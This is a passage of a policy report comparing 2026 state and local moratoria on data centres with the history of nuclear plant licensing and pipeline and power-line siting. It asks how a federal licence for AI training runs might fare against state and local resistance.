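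Compass later withdrew. Knuhtsen and colleagues count its withdrawal among the cancellations that hardly affect near-term supply, since nearly all of those projects had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. They are probably right about supply in 2026, but residents still stopped a very large project through an election and a lawsuit over procedure, without needing a moratorium.

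SoylentNews describes a 9-gigawatt Utah data centre, apparently the one disputed in Box Elder County, that would stay off the grid and run entirely on its own natural gas. It would use more than twice as much power as the whole state needs. Off-grid power largely answers the complaint that neighbours will pay for new transmission lines, but residents now worry about air pollution and noise from the plant. It also makes the developer less dependent on the utility and more dependent on whoever issues the air permits.

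### Local moratoria

Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report more than 300 local moratoriums, which are temporary legal pauses, usually on new applications. Local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025.

The published totals differ because they include different things. The Next Web's total of more than 500 includes limits on noise and distance from homes, which a developer can often design around. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), an open dataset, listed 222 measures in April, of which 148 were in force, but its total also includes measures on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mines.

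Local governments prefer pauses to bans partly for legal reasons. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) predicts that courts will strike down nearly any permanent ban, because a town generally can't exclude a lawful use of land altogether. That could threaten the permanent ban that 88% of voters approved in Monterey Park, California. A pause is easier to defend if the town has the power to adopt it, follows the right procedure and uses the time to write new rules. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* adds that a pause should serve a valid public purpose, such as protecting health, and should not single out particular applicants.

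Some local governments may lack the legal power to pause data centre development even briefly. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year moratorium although its attorney had warned that developers could sue. A state senator argued that Texas counties have no authority to impose such moratoria and asked the attorney general to investigate. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that several local governments elsewhere have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria after developers sued.

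### The state pauses of 2026

New York acted first. Its legislature passed a one-year pause on permits for data centres above 20 megawatts on 4 June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and issued a narrower order on 14 July. According to The National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, the order stops the state environmental agency from granting discretionary permits to data centres of 50 megawatts or more until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

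The New York order exempts any project whose application was complete by 14 July, and it doesn't affect local permits. It would delay a new 140-megawatt site that needed one of the state permits, but not a 40-megawatt site, which the legislature's bill would have stopped.

Texas mattered far more, because it has more planned capacity than any other state. In August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection and paused approvals for large new ones. Developers with their own gas plants could still go ahead. On 21 September Abbott blocked those too, by telling the state environmental regulator to issue no permits to data centre projects. In 2015 he had signed the state's 20-year tax exemption for data centres (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

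Stopping the permits proved difficult. Campaigners found that the regulator was still clearing some construction permits, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its electronic filing system and made developers apply on paper.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the freeze right after the vote. Ten days later his office told the regulator that the grid operator, ERCOT, had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and permits soon resumed. ERCOT had not yet published its findings, which are due on 10 December, and its separate pause on grid connections was still in place in late November. Hinojosa promises a new moratorium in January that would last until the legislature passes protections for residents.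 Republicans still control the state Senate, so passing those protections could take a long time.

On 8 September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, paused data centre projects on state land and said that the state lacked the authority for a general moratorium, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). A month later she told regulators to stop issuing air and water permits to new or expanding data centres until July 2027. Most large projects need at least one of those permits, so the effect is close to a general moratorium. Amazon complained that she had not consulted the workers, companies and towns affected, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

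Pennsylvania's measure looks more like a set of conditions than a pause, though news reports often group the state with these three. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) says developers must pay for their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and get the local government's consent before the state will issue permits. The consent requirement is the opposite of backstop authority, since a town's refusal also blocks the state's approval.

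The governors of New York, Texas and Oregon acted without new legislation, which let them move within weeks. But a governor can drop such a pause just as quickly, as Greg Abbott did in Texas.

### The SemiAnalysis audit

In September the research firm SemiAnalysis tried to measure how much construction the moratoria had delayed. It found three delayed projects totalling about 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts it expected American data centres to add in 2027.

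Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) describes how analysts, helped by AI agents, compared each active restriction with the records of thousands of projects. They counted a project as delayed only if the restriction covered its land and type of use, was in force when the project still needed an approval, left no way around it, and changed the completion date. For example, if a developer can't get transformers until 2028, a six-month pause on its zoning application in 2026 may not delay completion.

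Few projects met all of these conditions. Local moratoria covered areas with about 20 gigawatts of planned capacity, but the firm expected them to delay only 1.5 gigawatts. New York's order added the other 0.8 gigawatts. Michigan had 45 local moratoria, but they could affect almost no planned projects. In Brownsville, Texas, the city's moratorium doesn't apply to SpaceX's planned data centre because the city removed the site from its limits. A pause did work in one Pennsylvania township, which adopted it before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special exception. NorthPoint is still pursuing the project but will not get a local decision until next year.

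The biggest gap in the audit is Texas. The 2.3 gigawatts come entirely from local moratoria and the New York order, so they leave out Abbott's freeze on environmental permits, which began on 21 September. On 1 November Barkin and colleagues called a long freeze the largest single risk to SemiAnalysis's forecast, because Texas accounts for close to 30% of the capacity the firm expects the country to add in 2028.

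Abbott ended the freeze about two weeks later, which makes the omission less important for 2027. What happens next depends mainly on Hinojosa. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts, or as little as 1.5 if developers file early for their permits. Another year of pauses would delay more than 10 gigawatts. If Texas doesn't pause again, Rystad expects moratoria to delay about 1 gigawatt nationwide.

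The 38-gigawatt forecast is also open to doubt. SemiAnalysis counted 22 gigawatts as already going up and the other 16 as mostly financed, with work under way on the sites. The investor Brad Gerstner thinks the firm's 2027 forecasts are far too high. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) reply in *Datacenters 2027* that he was relying on a hunch and that they can see the buildings in satellite images. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term. If developers finished only those 22 gigawatts, 2.3 gigawatts would still be a modest delay, equal to about a tenth of the year's additions.

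### Other counts of blocked projects

Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition, reports much greater disruption. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. The group counted another $68 billion from April to June.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Capacity that moratoria will probably deliver late, without the Texas permit freeze | 2.3 gigawatts |
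| Data Center Watch, January to March 2026 | Announced value of projects that any local opposition blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| Cleanview, November 2026 | Planned capacity in states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause | 158.6 gigawatts |
| Rystad Energy, November 2026 | Capacity that a new Texas pause would delay if it lasted until September 2027 | About 3 gigawatts |

Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counts. Data Center Watch combines dead projects with those that are a few months late, and values them at their announced prices. A developer can announce a huge campus without having financing or a customer, so the country may lose no computing capacity if it is cancelled. A few projects can also dominate a dollar total. Project Jupiter alone has a higher price than the group's total for the quarter.

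Similarly, Cleanview's figure is much larger than Rystad's because it includes every planned project in nine states, many of which developers will never build or won't start for years. Rystad looks only at capacity it expects to exist, and finds that 16% of it still needs approval. Rystad also expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, a far bigger delay than the pauses cause.

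SemiAnalysis's definition has the opposite weakness. An audit of moratoria would miss Amazon's four buildings, which Loudoun County stopped without one, and Project Jupiter, which is years late because of permits and organised opposition. It would also miss projects that developers never proposed because a county looked hostile. The Economist's Archie Hall, who reported from Michigan and Ohio, thinks this deterrence is the bigger risk, though he guesses that it will affect where companies build more than how much they build.

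SemiAnalysis is probably right that local and state pauses will make little difference to the national total in 2027. Its method suits that question, and Rystad reached a similar answer independently. But both firms sell forecasts to clients, and outsiders can't check most of the underlying records. The 2027 estimate is also a poor guide to 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects another 62 gigawatts, because most of those projects haven't started construction and new governors will take office before many of them get their permits.

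Stricter terms for grid connections may outlast the pauses. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and put up collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, the owner of the example site would have to pledge up to $210 million. A big technology company can afford that, but a developer without a customer might not be able to.

### How much of this concerns training

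A data centre may store photographs, process payments, run a finished AI model or train a new one. Its noise and power demand don't depend much on which of these it does, and local officials often have no way to tell which it is doing. In September, consultants told Oregon legislators that there was only a vague picture of what kinds of data the state's estimated 144 data centres handle.

The state pauses don't separate training from other work. New York's order applies by size and exempts some uses, including certain research, but treats commercial developers the same whether they plan to train models or sell cloud storage. Even Executive Order 14318, which is specifically about AI, treats training and running models alike.

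The national moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez ties construction to the dangers of AI, but it too would regulate only buildings. Under the bill, the developer of the example run could still rent 100,000 chips in an existing data centre and start training the next day.

Local opposition would have trouble stopping a training run that needs only one 140-megawatt site, because the 38 gigawatts of capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 would be enough for about 270 of them. A company turned away in Oregon can look in Oklahoma, where a candidate for governor who wanted a moratorium lost.

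The largest runs are more exposed to local opposition. At the growth rate assumed earlier, a frontier run now takes about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 11 times as much as the example. Finishing it in the same 35 days on H100s would require about 1.5 gigawatts. Newer chips would reduce that considerably, and the developer could take longer or split the work between sites. Still, few places can supply that much power, and projects of that size attract the most opposition. The 2.3 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's audit would be negligible for the industry as a whole, but could have powered one such run.

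OpenAI has the most to lose among the leading developers. According to Cleanview, all of its planned sites are in states whose new governor backed a pause during the campaign. On election night, a county in Georgia postponed a decision on another OpenAI project, of 3.2 gigawatts. Either that site or Project Jupiter would be big enough for a frontier training run, but OpenAI could also use them to serve customers, and neither dispute depends on which use it chooses.

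People who oppose a data centre would not necessarily oppose a national training licence. Someone worried about bills or well water would get nothing from a licence that covered only the model, and would probably keep fighting the building after a federal agency had approved the training run. Someone who distrusts AI might welcome the licence. Local fights over data centres are good evidence that federal approval would not settle them, but only weak evidence of how the public would react to federal control over training.

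## Nuclear power: national licences and state resistance

Nuclear power is the closest American precedent for a training licence. Since 1954 a private company has needed federal permission to build and run a reactor, and only federal officials judge whether its radiation is dangerous. Reactors are few and expensive, and a bad accident could harm many people. Supporters of licensing fear that the largest AI models could also do harm on that scale. The states lost the legal argument over safety early on, but they still stopped several plants, including one that was finished and had a full federal licence.

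### The Atomic Energy Act and the reactor licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the federal government the only owner of reactors and their fuel, mainly for military reasons. Congress rewrote the act in 1954 to let private companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission both promoted and regulated the industry until the mid-1970s, when Congress moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

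A company traditionally needed two federal permissions to build and run a nuclear plant. It first applied for a construction permit, with a design and a safety analysis, and opponents could contest the application before a licensing board. When the plant was nearly complete, the company applied for an operating licence, which the NRC could grant in stages, starting with a licence to test the reactor at up to 5% of full power. Since 1989 the NRC has also offered a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction starts.

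After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, Congress required emergency planning to show that people near a plant could be protected in an accident. State and local governments were the obvious choice for this work because they run the police, roads and schools, and it gave them a new influence over the licence. But Congress also let the NRC accept a plan written by the utility alone, as the First Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988) explains, and this option later became very important.

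Congress left it to the states, not the NRC, to decide whether anyone needs a nuclear plant's electricity and whether the plant is a good investment.

### Minnesota's stricter limit

In 1969 the Northern States Power Company was building a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi River. The state's pollution agency gave it a waste permit that limited radioactive discharge to about 2% of what federal standards allowed, according to *Jurisdiction--Atomic Energy--Federal Pre-emption and State Regulation*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The company said it could not run the plant economically under that limit, and sued.

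The Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota* (1971), although the state had a reasonable case. The company could have obeyed both governments by meeting the stricter limit, and the Atomic Energy Act did not expressly make federal authority exclusive. The judges relied heavily on a 1959 amendment that let the federal agency hand over control of some less dangerous materials, but not reactors, to a state by agreement. They reasoned that Congress would not have needed to create such agreements if states already had the power. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1972 without an opinion.

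If Congress created a detailed training licence without a clause on state law, a developer could use the Minnesota case to challenge a state's stricter limits.

### California's economic moratorium

In 1976 California got around the federal monopoly by barring new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of high-level waste. Utilities were keeping spent fuel in pools beside their reactors. California argued that reactors might have to shut down if the pools filled up, leaving customers to pay for an unreliable source of power.

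Two utilities sued in 1978. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983). Congress had left states their traditional authority over whether a new power plant is needed, what type it should be, where it goes and what customers pay. An NRC licence meant that a plant was safe enough to build, but did not oblige anyone to build it.

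Under the opinion, states also could not ban new plants for safety reasons, or regulate how a plant is built or run even for economic reasons. California's moratorium would have been void if the state had justified it on safety grounds. The utilities had some evidence that safety was the real reason, because legislators had passed the law as an alternative to a ballot measure whose text referred to harm to California's land and people. The majority declined to investigate the motive, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and because a state that wanted no nuclear plants could refuse each one on economic grounds. Two justices who agreed with the result would have let a state ban new plants for safety reasons as well.

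Courts are not always so trusting. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that gave the legislature a say in whether the Vermont Yankee plant could keep running, because it found that concern about radiation had motivated them. The owner closed the plant the next year anyway, for economic reasons. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023), a legal analysis for Congress, concludes that federal law still severely limits what states can regulate.

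### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced in April 1965 that it would build a nuclear plant at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. The New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996) records how the plan grew.

| Date | Size | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 estimate | Not settled | $65–75 million | Not settled |
| 1967 estimate | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
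| 1969 estimate | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 estimate | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |
| Outcome | About 810 megawatts | $5.6 billion | Main construction finished in 1983 |

Borrowing costs, which grew with every delay, made up about $2 billion of the final cost. LILCO blamed most of the overrun on changing federal safety rules. The state's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, blamed $1.4 billion of it on the company's management and made shareholders pay that part.

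County officials at first helped LILCO prepare for an accident. In February 1983, after its own study, the county legislature resolved that no plan could protect residents, so the county would not adopt one. The resolution appears in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Pol. v. Suffolk Cty* (U.S. District Court, E.D. New York, 1985). The concern was plausible, because Long Island has water on three sides and heavy traffic even on ordinary days. Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county.

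Supporters of the plant sued, arguing that the county was regulating nuclear safety, which only the federal government may do. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. the County of Suffolk* (1987), holding that the county had merely refused to cooperate and had not prevented LILCO from seeking its licence. In a 1992 case about New York's radioactive waste, the Supreme Court made explicit the related principle that Congress cannot order a state to carry out a federal programme.

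But the county's refusal to cooperate nearly stopped the plant. In August 1985 an NRC licensing board denied LILCO an operating licence because the evacuation plan was inadequate without the county's help. The commissioners reversed the decision a year later. They told the board to assume that in a real accident county officials would do their best, and would follow LILCO's plan because they had no other.

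The federal government also had to test the plan. It scheduled a drill for 13 February 1986, with federal employees playing the missing local officials, and the county responded by making it a crime to play such a role without its approval. In 1984, President Reagan had assured a local congressman that his administration did not favour imposing federal authority over local objections to an evacuation plan. Roberts (1986), a White House lawyer who later became chief justice, argued in the memo *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* that this promise did not rule out a lawsuit, because the county opposed any plan at all rather than a particular one. Three days before the drill, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986), a federal court held that the Atomic Energy Act overrode the county's law, so the county could not punish people for taking part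 in the drill, though it could stay away itself.

In 1987 the NRC turned its assumption that local officials would use the only plan available into a general rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1987) said Congress had not intended a lack of local participation to block a substantially completed plant. New York and Massachusetts challenged the rule, but the First Circuit upheld it, finding the assumption reasonable. The assumption is probably right, but the county's main objection was that the plan would fail even if everyone followed it, and the NRC still had to judge that plant by plant.

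An order from the White House (1988) told the Federal Emergency Management Agency to step in wherever a state or locality refused to plan for nuclear emergencies. The agency would arrange warnings, shelters and help with evacuation, and could take command if no competent local authority was available. It would also seek repayment from the utility or the government that had refused.

By then New York had turned to LILCO's finances. In 1986 the legislature created a public authority with the power to take over the company and close the plant. The Public Service Commission rejected a rate increase in September 1987. A nuclear industry group took this as a warning that LILCO would get no increase if the plant was licensed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (1988). The company was close to bankruptcy, and in May 1988 it agreed in principle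 to sell the plant to the state for $1. In return, the state would let it raise its rates by about 5% a year for at least three years.

The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. LILCO had already promised New York that it would never use it.

No American utility had previously scrapped a completed nuclear plant without opening it. LILCO had run low-power tests in 1985, expecting a full licence, and the tests made the reactor radioactive. Closing the plant cost about $965 million, including dismantling and property taxes. According to the New York State Comptroller, the average Long Island household paid an extra $424 in 1994 for a plant that had never sold any electricity.

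It is hard to say how much of this the evacuation dispute caused. The plant's backup generators failed a test in 1983, LILCO handled a hurricane badly in September 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster happened seven months later. A cheaper plant with a more popular owner might have survived the county's refusal. Still, the delay added interest to LILCO's debts, which made the company more dependent on the state officials who set its prices.

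### Seabrook

The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire faced much the same objection but still opened. About 140,000 people lived within ten miles, and up to 70,000 crowded the nearby beaches in summer, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook Clears Another Hurdle to Start-up*. Six of the towns in the evacuation zone were in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit plans for them. The utility wrote the plans instead, as the NRC's new rule allowed (Los Angeles Times' *Seabrook Evacuation Plans Tentatively Approved*). The NRC voted 3–0 to license the plant on 1 March 1990, and it began regular full-power operation that August.

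Massachusetts had less to bargain with than New York. Seabrook's main owner was a New Hampshire company, so Massachusetts regulators did not set most of its prices, and New Hampshire's governor for much of the 1980s strongly supported the plant. Once the NRC could accept a substitute evacuation plan, Massachusetts could do little except sue. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. NRC* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the full-power licence in 1991 but found that the NRC had not properly explained one of its decisions on the earlier low-power licence.

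The delay still cost the owners heavily. They had waited 17 years from their application for a construction permit, the plant cost about $6.5 billion, and the main owner went bankrupt. A lawyer for local opponents told the Roanoke Times that they had been "instrumental in the collapse of nuclear power in this country". That overstates their role, because American utilities had stopped proposing new plants about ten years earlier. But investors who had watched Shoreham and Seabrook had good reason not to put money into new plants.

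### Yucca Mountain

Congress itself tried to settle a siting dispute over Yucca Mountain, Nevada, where the Department of Energy wanted to bury the country's spent fuel. A 1982 law let the chosen state veto a site, but Congress could override the veto by a majority vote in each chamber. In 1987 Congress told the department to stop studying other sites. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, and its politicians saw the decision as an abuse of a small state.

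President Bush approved the site in 2002 and Governor Kenny Guinn vetoed it. Congress overrode the veto within months, by 306 votes to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate.

The override settled only where the repository would go. The department still needed a licence from the NRC, and did not apply for one until 2008. Nevada filed more than 200 technical objections and refused permanent water rights. One of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader in 2007 and used the position to cut the project's budget. In 2010 the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress then stopped funding the project. NRC staff finished their safety review in 2015, after a court ordered them to resume it. They found the plan met most of the requirements but advised against authorising construction, partly because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights.

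Nobody has built the repository, and the government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste. California's condition for new nuclear plants has therefore gone unmet for half a century. Congress had to vote only once to override Nevada's veto, but the project needed money and political support for decades, so Nevada could keep looking for a time when the project lacked both. Officials later concluded that they should seek a community's consent first.

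### Who compares AI with nuclear power

Mark and Scher use the NRC as one of three models for approving AI, alongside the aviation and drug regulators. They draw on it mostly for accident prevention. A reactor must have safety features before it may operate, and they suggest that a frontier model should likewise have to run on computers that are cut off from outside networks and protected against anyone copying its weights out.

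They also see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for keeping AI research secret. The act restricts certain information about nuclear weapons even when private scientists produce it. Physicists had begun withholding results before the government asked them to. One unpublished finding was that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite's properties wrongly, turned to heavy water instead, and never got enough of it. Secrecy can evidently slow a rival, although here it depended on the rival making a mistake.

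Mark and Scher expect research secrecy to be much harder to defend in court than a licence for models. The government would be stopping people from publishing ideas, so it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Other supporters are more interested in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence in May 2023, and Belfield uses the same comparison to argue for controlling chips. Opponents of regulation use nuclear history as a warning. The investor Marc Andreessen, in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), blames excessive caution for holding back nuclear power and fears the same for AI.

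Both sides mainly argue about whether strict national control is wise and give less attention to the history of state resistance. Mark and Scher examine three kinds of legal challenge to AI licensing, none of which is a conflict with state law.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Suffolk County had influence because a reactor accident would endanger its own residents first. The NRC needed county officials, or a convincing substitute for them, to show that the plant was safe. An AI model has no evacuation zone, because someone who stole its weights in Virginia could use them against a hospital in Ohio, and a sheriff near the data centre could do little about it. A county therefore could not block a training licence by refusing to plan for an accident, unless Congress made local help a condition of the licence. Congress might do this unintentionally, for example by requiring local police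 to protect the site or a utility to cut its power in an emergency. If so, it should say from the start who can stand in for a local government that refuses. Congress allowed for a utility's own evacuation plan in 1980, but the NRC took seven years to write a rule that dealt properly with a local refusal.

Reactor licensing and AI training also have very different timescales. In May 2025 President Trump told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. This was meant to be fast, but it is about 16 times as long as the 35-day example run. At the pace of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, a developer could match the planned model with a quarter of the compute by the end of an 18-month review. Reactor designs change far more slowly, so an application is still useful after a long review.

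Closing the Shoreham plant removed the danger it posed, but shutting a data centre does nothing about copies of a model that are already elsewhere. Nuclear fuel is easier to control than a model because it is a physical substance that few facilities can make. The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence to possess it as well as to run a reactor. Advanced chips resemble nuclear fuel more than models do, because they too are physical and few facilities can make them. ControlAI's proposed licence for large data centres is therefore closer to nuclear law than its proposed licence for training.

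A training licence also serves a different purpose from a construction permit. An unfinished reactor contains no fuel and can't irradiate anyone, so a construction permit mostly prevents a company from spending billions on a bad design. A model can become dangerous during training, which makes the case for acting early stronger for AI than for reactors. But AI regulators have much less evidence to work from than Minnesota and the federal government, which could argue about a measurable amount of radioactivity.

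### What states would keep under a nuclear-style AI licence

Suppose Congress gave a federal agency exclusive authority over AI safety, as it did with radiation, and Illinois then banned training runs until the agency had a reliable test for dangerous abilities. California's moratorium on new nuclear plants was similar, but California could justify it by the cost of electricity. Illinois would struggle to find an economic reason for objecting to the computation rather than the building. Its ban would probably fail, and states would therefore keep less power over training than they have over nuclear plants.

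States and counties would be in a much better position on data centres. Under the California ruling, they could probably still refuse a site because of its water use or the cost of new power lines. A county that cited fear of superintelligence would have a much weaker case. Local officials would then have good reason to talk only about water and bills, whatever their voters were worried about, and it would become harder to tell how much of the opposition was really about AI.

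A hostile state would have less financial power over an AI developer than New York had over LILCO. LILCO could sell electricity only at prices the state approved, whereas OpenAI sets its own prices and has customers everywhere. The state still has to approve what the local utility charges a data centre, so it could make a site expensive to run. A developer would be most exposed if it had put billions of dollars into one large campus and still needed the state's agreement on power.

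Shoreham also shows how expensive it is to leave a dispute until the end. If an authority stopped the example run on its last day, the developer would lose about $168 million in rent but could use the chips for something else. An owner who finished a data centre but could not get power for it would be in a position more like LILCO's. Governments therefore have a stronger reason to settle objections to a data centre before construction starts, even if the licence for a particular training run comes years later.

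## Pipelines and power lines: overriding regional refusals

Unlike a nuclear plant, a pipeline or power line may have to cross several states and thousands of properties, and one refusal can leave a gap in the route. In 1947 Congress largely solved this problem for natural gas by letting pipeline companies take the land they need. It has never given power line developers as much help, and they have had far more trouble with state refusals. But states have also stopped gas pipelines that had full federal approval.

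### Federal certificates for gas pipelines

A company that wants to build a gas pipeline between states needs a certificate of "public convenience and necessity" from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The commission weighs the pipeline's benefits against the harm to landowners, the environment and existing customers. It usually expects contracts from customers who will pay to use the pipeline. Once FERC grants the certificate, states and localities can't use their own laws to prohibit the pipeline or delay it unreasonably.

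The Natural Gas Act of 1938 originally gave pipeline companies no way to get the land they needed. Some states would not let a company take land for a pipeline that delivered no gas there, so a company with a certificate could still lack a route. In 1947 Congress gave certificate holders federal eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for compensation.

In *Clearing the Path for Power*, Blaug and Nichols (2025) credit this system with producing a national network. Both are former FERC lawyers who wrote the paper for a coalition that wants more power lines. They report that companies built 14,600 miles of interstate pipeline between 2000 and 2011, and that FERC has taken about 18 months on average to approve a project.

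Congress did leave the states one strong power. Under the Clean Water Act, a pipeline that might discharge into a river or wetland needs a water quality certificate from the state, and a lawful refusal blocks the project. New York refused certificates to three pipelines between 2016 and 2020. A state that doesn't act within a year loses its power to refuse. A similar law on coastal land lets the U.S. secretary of commerce override a state's objection, but the Clean Water Act has no such provision.

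### PennEast

In 2015 PennEast applied to build a 116-mile pipeline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey, at a cost of about $1 billion. FERC granted the certificate in 2018, on the usual condition that the company get its remaining permits before starting construction. PennEast could begin taking land in the meantime, and it went to court for the parcels it could not buy, including 42 that New Jersey controlled.

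New Jersey argued that a private company could not sue a state without the state's consent. A district court sided with PennEast, but an appeals court sided with New Jersey. In June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the court's opinion that the states accepted federal eminent domain when they ratified the Constitution, and that the federal government has always been able to pass this power to private companies. Otherwise, almost any project that Congress authorised might need the consent of every state it crossed.

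PennEast abandoned the pipeline three months later. It still lacked New Jersey's water quality certificate and wetlands permits, according to Farah (2021), in *PennEast cancels pipeline despite Supreme Court win*, and it had already agreed not to take the 42 parcels. The Court had given the company a right to the land, but not to build across the wetlands on it, so New Jersey could still block the pipeline by withholding the permits.

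### The backstop authority for power lines

In 1935, Congress gave federal regulators authority over interstate electricity rates but left decisions about power line routes to the states, because most lines were local and belonged to utilities that the states already regulated. The developer of a long line now needs approval from each state along the route. According to *Feds May Need Power To Take State Lands For New Grid* (Wigmore, Tuck and Rondinelli, 2021), every state has historically been able to block a line it opposes.

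In 2005 Congress created a backstop authority meant to let FERC approve some transmission lines without a state's agreement. According to Marten Law's *Federal Climate Initiatives Aim to Speed Siting of Transmission Lines*, the Department of Energy first has to designate a national corridor, an area that needs more transmission capacity. FERC can then issue a permit for a line inside the corridor. The department designated two corridors in 2007, one in the mid-Atlantic states and one in the southwest.

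Two court rulings disabled the system before FERC had used it. The 2005 law let FERC act if a state had "withheld approval" for more than a year. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that this phrase covered a state that failed to decide but not one that refused, so a state could stop a line by rejecting it within a year. In 2011 another appeals court cancelled both corridors because the department had not properly consulted the states, according to Winston & Strawn's *Will the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act Accelerate Transmission Development*.

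Congress repaired the law in 2021. JD Supra, a legal news site, lists three situations in which FERC may now issue a permit for a line in a national corridor:

- The state has not decided within a year of the application or of the corridor's designation, whichever is later.
- The state has approved the line on conditions that make it uneconomic or useless for relieving congestion.
- The state has refused.

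FERC wrote detailed rules in 2024. It had considered reviewing applications while states were still deciding, but dropped the idea to give states more opportunity to act first, according to S&P Global (2024). A developer may therefore spend a year on the state's process before the federal one begins.

Even the repaired authority is weaker than a gas certificate. A developer with a backstop permit can take private land but not state land, so a state could still block a line that has to cross a park or riverbank it owns. FERC also can't act until the Department of Energy designates a corridor. By November 2025, twenty years after Congress created the backstop, nobody had used it to build a line. The department was considering three new corridors but had designated none, so FERC had nowhere to use its power.

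### Why gas pipelines got built

Developers completed 888 miles of high-capacity power lines in 2024, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2013. Blaug and Nichols blame much of the decline on the approval process. State regulators generally count only the benefits to their own state, so a state in the middle of a route has little reason to accept lines that carry power to other states. Some states also reserve eminent domain for utilities with customers there. FERC, by contrast, considers regional and national needs when it reviews a gas pipeline. Anyone challenging its decision must go directly to a federal appeals court within a fixed time, and the pipeline's certificate normally stays in force during the case.

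This convincingly explains why power lines are slow, but not the whole decline since 2013. States had much the same authority then, and developers still built more than four times as much as in 2024. Paying for power lines is also a problem. A gas pipeline's customers usually sign contracts before the company applies, whereas a power line may help many utilities that disagree about how to divide the cost. Blaug and Nichols accept that these disputes are part of the problem. If Congress gave power lines the same legal treatment as gas pipelines, approvals would probably become faster, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the cost.

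Pipelines are also mostly underground. History News Network's *Powerline Politics in the 1970s and Today* observes that rural landowners object more to what companies build above ground than to what they bury.

### The Minnesota power line

A state government can override its own localities more easily than Congress can override a state, but the localities may still resist. In the early 1970s two associations of rural electric cooperatives planned a power line of more than 400 miles from a coal plant in North Dakota to the outskirts of Minneapolis. About 170 miles of it would cross western Minnesota, on nearly 700 towers about 180 feet high, in places running diagonally across cultivated fields.

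Farmers told their county boards that the towers would interfere with irrigation and crop spraying, that the utilities had exaggerated the need for power, and that the high voltage might harm people and livestock. In 1974 the counties refused or delayed the permits. A state environmental council then took over the decision under a new siting law, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020). The council found no evidence of harm to health and approved the line.

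Farmers came to the council's hearings to argue about whether to build the line, but the council could only decide where it went. Minnesota Public Radio's *Power Lines* (1976) reported that the council had 180 days to act after another state agency certified the need for the line, and that it believed the law did not let it reject or postpone construction. The opponents, organised as No Power Line, Inc., lost in the state supreme court in 1977.

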